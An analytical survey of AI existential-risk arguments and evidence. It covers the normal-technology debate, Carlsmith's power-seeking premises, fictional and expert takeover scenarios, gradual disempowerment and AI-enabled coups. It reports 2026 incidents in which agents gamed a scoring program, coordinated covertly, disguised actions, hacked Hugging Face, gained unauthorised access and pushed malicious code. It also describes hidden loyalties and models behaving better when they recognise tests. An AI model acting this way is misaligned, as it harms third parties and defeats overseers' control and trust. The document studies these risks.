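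Permits and protests could slow construction, but a single country that waived its rules could grow so fast that it soon had most of the world's industry. Natural resources would not stop this growth early. Capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans would provide about 100 times as much energy as people use now.

### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. They distinguish the invention of a capability from the products that apply it and from its adoption by people and organisations. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and AI code editors as a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals use these editors to make simple apps. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which usually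 takes longest.

Different obstacles slow each stage. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand testing on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make institutions cautious. Existing technology has also already sped up many of the easy parts of a job, so AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think an AI cannot remove these obstacles by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it.

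Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look too much at the most cautious institutions. Hospitals rarely use AI to predict sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't show how people use AI. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

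Alexander argues more convincingly that average adoption may not matter much. In *AI 2027*, the important users are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models, so they could reach superintelligence before AI is widely adopted in the rest of the economy.

He also disputes the lesson drawn from the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he attributes the delay to how inefficiently AI learns, which could improve. His argument is convincing about learning, but less so about how soon AI would be allowed to drive. Society lets teenagers drive because it has long experience of how they behave, and it would want some experience of a new kind of driver however quickly that driver learned.

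### What both sides accept, and what happened in 2026

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides broadly accept that AI will behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They also agree that AI could soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems and consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous.

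*AI 2027* argues that AI companies can build strong AGI by automating their own research, probably within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would instead need long experience in the real world to reach that level, which limits the pace.

The joint essay also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, AI exceeded this prediction within a year, when AI agents found the proof for the Millennium Prize problem, although people had chosen the problem. A Quanta Magazine journalist had expected AI to find only niche uses in mathematics, but concluded after months of reporting that fundamental change was coming.

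The economy has changed far less. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked in May 2026 whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his answer as being that economic growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate.

Findings on young workers are more mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not noticeably dropped. The news site Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI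 had substantially cut hiring.

These results fit both views, since both sides expected modest economic effects before strong AGI. *AI is not normal technology* makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that the technology is normal. The results count against the prediction that brilliant mathematics would transform the economy within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to speed up much more than drug development, which is consistent with the results, but their main claim is about a time when AI can replace human researchers in general, and AI cannot yet do that.

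Performance in everyday work is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view than breakthroughs in capability, as it is for Erdil's long timelines. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. AI companies now sell assistants that send email and buy things for their users, so the test now depends on how reliably they do it.

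### Which effects a catastrophe would need

An existential catastrophe could happen without a century of progress in a decade, or even a visible rise in economic growth. How much slow adoption would protect people depends on what AI would have to change to cause each outcome.

| Outcome | What would have to happen | Protection from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does most of the important work and makes most of the important decisions | Strong |
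| AI takeover | AI gains enough access, money and help to defeat resistance, and can keep its chips and power stations running | Partial, because there is less for it to seize |
| Extinction | Something kills people everywhere, including isolated survivors | Weak, if it takes only a few physical steps |

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or wait for a hospital to change its procedures. Their case for safety depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on making society more resilient. A biological attack, for example, still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to obtain. Thompson accepts their view of the economy but not their view of the risks, and the first can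 be right even if the second is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that acts without permission. Regulation, legal liability and professional caution slow adoption because people and companies obey rules or fear the consequences of breaking them, but a misaligned AI might do neither. Chemistry, construction times and shortages of materials would still limit it, and it might have to keep its experiments and factories small to avoid discovery.

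Physical limits are less restrictive for someone who wants to do harm. Drug trials take years partly because a company has to show that its product is safe, which the maker of a weapon does not have to do. Slow progress in medicine is therefore only weak evidence that AI could not help to create a biological weapon quickly, though the maker would still need a way to find out whether it worked.

Slow adoption limits how much an AI can reach. If a power company has not connected AI to its control systems, an AI has to break in or persuade an employee to help. Once the company has connected it, the AI already has some of the access it would need. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power are external to the AI, and should be. These limits protect people only while companies and governments choose to keep them.

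An AI that took control would also need a working economy. Today, people mine the metals, repair the power lines and run the factories that make chips, so an AI that killed them would soon be unable to keep itself running. It could still rule over people who did this work. Robots that could maintain and reproduce the whole supply chain would end this dependence, so an industrial explosion would make extinction more feasible, even if people had started it to become rich.

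## Scenarios in which AI takes control from humans

AI that could run the world's factories without people would be dangerous only if it tried to take control of them. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a careful argument that some AI systems would try and might succeed. It covers the years up to 2070 and excludes deliberate misuse by people.

### The power-seeking argument

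The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
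| Some unsafe systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. And they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence, because it might be mediocre at everything else. The 65% estimate reflects how Carlsmith saw AI progress in 2021. AI agents can now plan and finish long software tasks, so a much higher estimate is reasonable today.

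People would build these systems because they are useful. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for whoever employs them, but inclined to seize power when they see a chance. Even if everyone knew this, people who refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those who used them. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that specialised tools could do the same work without any system that plans for itself. AI companies now compete to sell agents, which makes that less likely.

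Carlsmith finds the difficulty of alignment much harder to judge. A system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, and its makers can also limit its abilities and supervise it. But training selects for behaviour that scores well, and developers neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives behind it. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. A system whose objectives extend beyond its tests also has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. On the other hand, training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might remove most of the tendency to seek power, testing would reveal many faults, and companies that released an unsafe system could be liable for the damage.

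A misaligned system might seek power because nearly any objective is easier to achieve with money, computing power and freedom from interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Such a system might resist people's efforts to stop it, which makes the failure different in kind from an industrial accident. Carlsmith notes that radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. His damage threshold of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

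Damage on that scale would still fall far short of defeating humanity. To do that, AI systems would need ways to stay hidden, computing power, money, people they could hire or deceive, and machines they could run without human help. Defenders would have AI too, and a frightening failure might lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. But humans could lose control without any single AI taking over, just as chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them even though no one person rules them.

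The loss of power also has to be permanent. It could be permanent if an AI had copied itself so widely that people could remove it only by destroying every computer, or if it controlled weapons that would make any fight ruinous. People might then settle for sharing power, but an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep enlarging its share. Carlsmith is nearly certain that it would be an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost power without choosing to, though he allows that the AI systems might create a good future anyway.

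### Why the product can mislead

Carlsmith did not put much weight on the resulting 5%. When he entered high and low guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain, which is nearly right in 2026, and leaving the others alone gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

The figure should probably rise further, because Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise allowed for up to 50 years of progress on safety.

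Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the estimate. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People also find it hard to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had already happened. Carlsmith accepts that these biases exist, but points out that using very few premises can make it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. His version with three premises also gave about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

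A chain of conditions also leaves out scenarios that don't meet all of them. A system without all three properties might still seek power, or someone might build a dangerous one out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two. That now looks too small, because his argument mostly concerns systems that companies deploy because they seem safe enough, and an AI could also take control inside a company that is still training or testing it. If that route had an additional probability of, say, 5%, the total would double.

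### Three scenarios

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fictional takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematical problems, using an enormous number of chips. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants without the company controlling it. It hides this and copies itself to computers outside the company. It then acquires money, gets help from people who often don't know they are working for an AI, and holds back rival AI projects. Later it causes a pandemic, and the survivors come to depend on AI and robots for medicine and labour. Sable eventually makes itself far more intelligent and builds an industry that doesn't need people. Humanity dies out as that industry takes over the planet.

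This story needs one AI to get well ahead of the others and go unnoticed for a long time, but it does not need a sudden intelligence explosion. Sable is not superintelligent when it escapes, and it puts off making itself smarter because it cannot yet be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict these particular events. They compare the situation to playing against a far stronger chess program, where anyone can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. The comparison works well for an AI that already has an overwhelming advantage, but less well for the early part of the story. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas Sable at that stage still depends on other people's chips, money and labour.

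In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, people hand over control themselves. Safety researchers at the leading American company find evidence that the AI doing most of its research is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials considers a pause but votes to continue because China is only months behind. The AI then designs a successor that serves the AI's goals instead of the company's. The successor is so useful and persuasive that the government gives it more and more authority. America and China race to build robots and weapons, until their AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AI systems. Once robots can run the economy, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

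80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit whose podcast interviewed Kokotajlo, summarizes the scenario as AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. This requires software to advance from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a robot economy able to replace people to grow in the two or three years after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two estimates of how fast automated industry could grow, and only the faster one, a doubling every six months, comes close to allowing a robot economy that soon. The point of no return comes much earlier than the deaths, possibly with the committee's vote in 2027.

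Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described a faster route in a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026). *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the scenario. A company automates its AI research, and a group of AI agents inside it gains effective control of the company and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies, each more capable than any person, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the American government. All of this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months.

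Christiano's scenario requires the fastest software progress of the three, but no new factories or robots before the takeover. Slow change in the physical economy would therefore give little reassurance that it won't happen. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this, because they expect AI to need long experience of the real world.

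Christiano attached these odds and conditions:

| Event | Period | Condition | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | Maybe one in three |
| AI takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

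The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). If the risk is the same each year, it corresponds to about 21% a year, which fits "significantly more than 10%". Dividing 10% by one third does not give the chance that superintelligence would take over, because only the one-third figure assumes no slowdown. "More like 10% than 1%" is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

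Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. Christiano cited the recent production of hundreds of mathematical results by AI in about a month, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. His estimate is therefore subject to the uncertainty in that finding. He also thinks slowing down would be hard once the danger was clear, because AI companies' security is so weak that a rival state could steal their models or methods and race ahead. In his view, no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

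Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. This could mean that Christiano's reasoning has held up well. It also means that the argument that AI would seize control is old, and that the new evidence is mostly about how fast AI will develop.

### From takeover to extinction

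Carlsmith's six premises could all be true without anyone dying. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to be able to reach isolated survivors and do without human labour, and it would have to either have a reason to kill everyone or not care whether they live.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons in their book why it would be lethal. People could build a rival superintelligence, so an AI might kill them as a precaution. People also use land and energy that the AI could put to other purposes. Even if the AI didn't intend to kill anyone, expanding its industry with no regard for people would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

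Carlsmith agrees that an AI would not need to hate people to harm them. But he observes that it could gain most of its power peacefully, for example by selling valuable goods and services. Its developers might also have succeeded in training it not to hurt people directly, even if they had failed to stop it from seeking power. And a slight concern for human welfare might be enough to save everyone, since keeping eight billion people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that living, free people are almost never the most efficient way to satisfy an alien preference, so an AI that cared about something resembling people might still replace them.

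This dispute is about the goals of AI systems that do not exist yet, and neither side can test its answer. The answer greatly affects estimates of extinction. Someone might put the chance of takeover at 10%, the chance that the AI would then have a motive to kill everyone at 50%, and the chance that it would also have the means at 50%. That gives a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route. The other 7.5% covers takeovers that some people survive, which are also existential catastrophes if they are permanent.

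### The July attack at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI acted in a way that resembled the opening of Christiano's scenario. The company was testing how well its models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

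The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

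Some agents did much more than cheat on their own tests. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside the scope of their task. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions.

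OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet in late May, but the staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. Their repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. By then, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

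The attack on Hugging Face is direct evidence that a misaligned goal can lead AI to seek power. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group. But as far as the investigation shows, the agents did not try to take over OpenAI or to outlast the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised their actions to fool the scoring program, not people, and did not seem interested in hiding their reasoning. The attack had faded by 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of its main coordinators. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they can't rule out worse behaviour later. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

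### The UK institute's test of Claude

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar surprise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. The institute says no harm resulted.

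In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that the institute had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its behaviour. The rate of nine in 43 is weak evidence about ordinary use, because it comes from one difficult task with safeguards off. The model was also trying to get a test answer, not lasting control of anything.

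Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the problem may be shrinking, but if the models behave well because they recognise a test, that behaviour might disappear in real use.

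### METR's judgement of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It gives three main reasons: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

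In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

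The verdict is good evidence that Anthropic's models of July 2026 could not have taken over. It gives little assurance about their successors, because a safety argument that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. It also does not show that a more capable model would attempt a takeover, since the reviewers found the evidence about alignment inadequate rather than alarming. The review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

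### Objections to the takeover argument

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people struggle for survival and dominance because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI need not have them because it did not evolve. The usual reply is that an AI could have a reason to resist being switched off without having these drives. Even if its only goal is to fetch coffee, it will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. This reply assumes that the AI pursues its goals persistently over long periods. An AI that did each task and then stopped would have little reason to resist being switched off.

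The behavior of OpenAI's agents doesn't fully fit either side's view. Wijk and colleagues saw agents end or break their own runs to get information for the others, which doesn't look like a survival instinct. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the first year since the book's publication, stresses that the agents also investigated "their own mortality". Both observations make sense if the agents treated their continued existence as a resource to protect or give up, depending on what their shared goal required. Zador and LeCun may therefore be right that AI lacks a survival drive but wrong to find this reassuring, because a group of agents can keep pursuing a goal after any one of them has stopped.

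A simpler objection is that current models mostly behave well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search, which did not cover the UK institute's case, found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and nothing else as serious. In all four, people had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

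Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the overall rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, understates how often the model attacked when it could. Anthropic had found three of the four cases in a smaller set of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The larger search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could not find misbehaviour that stayed within Anthropic's own systems.

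A low failure rate is less reassuring when there are many chances to fail. If each of a million tasks had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. The good record still offers some reassurance. The agents that misbehaved at OpenAI discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and models that were all patiently hiding a plan for takeover would probably have been more careful.

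Many people expect early failures to give enough warning. Weak systems are likely to misbehave clumsily, so people would see the problem while they could still fix it. Carlsmith agrees that such warnings are likely, and his probabilities allow for them, but he gives three reasons not to rely on them:

- Noticing a problem does not solve it. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw and leave its cause in place.
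- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect, so visible failures may become rarer even if alignment has not improved.
- Some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or the reward is worth it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the world has still not stopped climate change.

The events of summer 2026 support both sides. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its security. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety. So warnings can change what companies do. But OpenAI had missed the significance of its own agents' behaviour for more than a month, and the attack came days after it thought it had fixed the problem. That delay was tolerable with these agents, which were trying to deceive a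 scoring program, but it might not be with agents trying to deceive people.

The most general doubt is about the quality of the evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found it too weak to justify much confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, a health-care system predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, so it rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill white patients, on whom hospitals had spent more. She found little evidence that systems learn the wrong goal even when trained on the right one. The case for power-seeking rested mainly on theory, because there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in real systems. Most of the six researchers she interviewed, all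 of whom worked on existential risk from AI, considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative.

The July attack is arguably the public example that was missing in 2023, because agents pursued an unintended goal by seeking access they had not been given. It makes the claim that there is no risk harder to defend, but it does not settle whether such behaviour would grow into a permanent loss of human control, so the other half of Hadshar's conclusion still holds. She notes that badly specified goals could cause a catastrophe only if they were subtle enough for people to trust the system with high stakes, and then led it far from what people intended. In one experiment she cites, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than weaker ones, and the change sometimes came very suddenly. If powerful AI behaves in the same way, the next failure could be much larger than those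 so far.

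## Scenarios of catastrophe without an AI takeover

Humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI tries to take it. Institutions that no longer need people could stop serving them, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or attackers could use AI to do damage from which civilisation never recovers. Making AI pursue the goals its owners intend would not by itself prevent these outcomes, and it could make it easier for a small group to seize power.

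### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition between firms and between states. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A firm needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Every known society has depended on people in this way, so it is hard to tell how well votes and laws would protect them if institutions no longer needed their work.

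The process would have roughly six steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including management and administration.
2. Firms and states that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't.
3. States come to get most of their revenue from AI instead of wages, and AI does the work of their officials and soldiers.
4. Governments lose little by ignoring citizens, whose labour and cooperation no longer matter much.
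5. Losses in one area weaken people in others. Those who profit from AI can buy political influence, for example, and AI-made culture can persuade people to hand over more decisions.
6. People no longer have enough resources or influence to reverse the process.

The early stages of disempowerment could feel like success. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. If the economy grew 20-fold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 10%, they would be twice as rich and have little obvious reason to object.

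The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have no incentive to look after their people, and that governments should pass the tax before AI puts them in the same situation. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, but their citizens have little say in government, a condition closer to relative disempowerment. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and it still needs its citizens' labour.

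None of this requires a sudden jump in what AI can do, though Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" could still mean only a few years. Steady progress in AI could also displace people suddenly. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and AI gradually reduce their human share. But if firms are either all human or all AI, a small improvement that makes AI production cheaper can wipe out the human firms at once.

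People might lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want even though a person is still nominally in charge.

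### Whether ownership, votes and advice would protect people

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether people would lose economic power. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

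The law could help keep ownership in human hands. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that are run by AI but owned by people. A human owner would have little reason to let the company spend its assets on the AI's private goals. In response to the worry about disempowerment, the paper argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, but it concedes that some kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

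Ownership protects people only while a state enforces it, and it protects them unequally. Today, someone who loses their savings can usually keep working. In an economy that didn't need workers, a person without capital would depend entirely on public payments, and a single bad law could put a person with a little capital in the same position. Davidson accepts that economic power would become very concentrated among people, but objects to the further claim that everyone would lose it.

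Voters could demand a share of the income from AI or limits on its use, and would have the most bargaining power early on. But votes have force because officials, courts and soldiers respect the result. Formal power can outlast real power. For example, the British government still acts in the monarch's name. The monarchy's history also counts against a quiet decline, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

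AI advisers could warn people that they were at risk of losing power. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could be disempowered if they had truthful AI, because they would want to know about the risk and would have every reason to act. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

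A warning is less useful to people who would lose out to competitors by acting on it. Suppose one company lets AI make its decisions in seconds, while its rival waits a day for managers to understand each one. The rival may lose its customers even if its owners know exactly what the delay protects. A government could impose the same delay on both companies, but governments face a similar choice when they compete with each other. Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because few states and companies lead in AI, and because AI could help them negotiate.

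Davidson also gives a stronger version of the argument, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. Their AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power, and people who hand more over to it gain an advantage over those who don't. Users come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and ideologies spread that justify the handover. Davidson doubts that this halfway state would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be much more dangerous.

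People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the decline worse but none that would slow it. Societies notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička finds this only partly reassuring, because the expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe conflict before any such AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

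The last step, at which nobody has any realistic way to recover power, has the weakest support, because a decline over years or decades would give people many chances to intervene, with AI to help them. The earlier steps are much better supported, and they could leave most people with little influence and a few with a great deal.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A small group could also take power deliberately, as Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Overthrowing a government has always required the help of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in the Soviet leadership collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this obstacle.

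Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into its systems. These pass the usual security tests, the armed forces adopt them, and they later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in government control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to build up power.

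Obedience makes AI more dangerous in a coup because copies of one system are likely to make the same choice. If a coup needed 20 commanders and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to take part, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. If copies of a single AI system held all 20 posts and that system had an 80% chance of obeying, the chance would be close to 80%. Real commanders influence one another, so their refusals are less independent than this example assumes, but a leader using AI would still have far fewer decision-makers to persuade.

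The same property could make AI a safeguard. If the system had a 99% chance of refusing illegal orders, replacing the commanders with it would be no more dangerous than keeping them. The danger therefore depends greatly on whether developers align AI with the law or with whoever gives the orders. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is not misaligned in the usual sense, but it would carry out any illegal order that user gave.

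A leader who controlled an AI's training could remove such a refusal, so rules for AI behaviour are not enough on their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable AI among several independent bodies, and buying AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. With several suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would not give anyone control of a whole army.

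Exclusive access is most dangerous during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could be worth years of ordinary progress. If progress were slow, rivals would have time to catch up, but the other two methods could still work. A leader could replace soldiers and officials over decades, and each step could look like a normal efficiency measure. A secret loyalty could go unnoticed in military systems for years.

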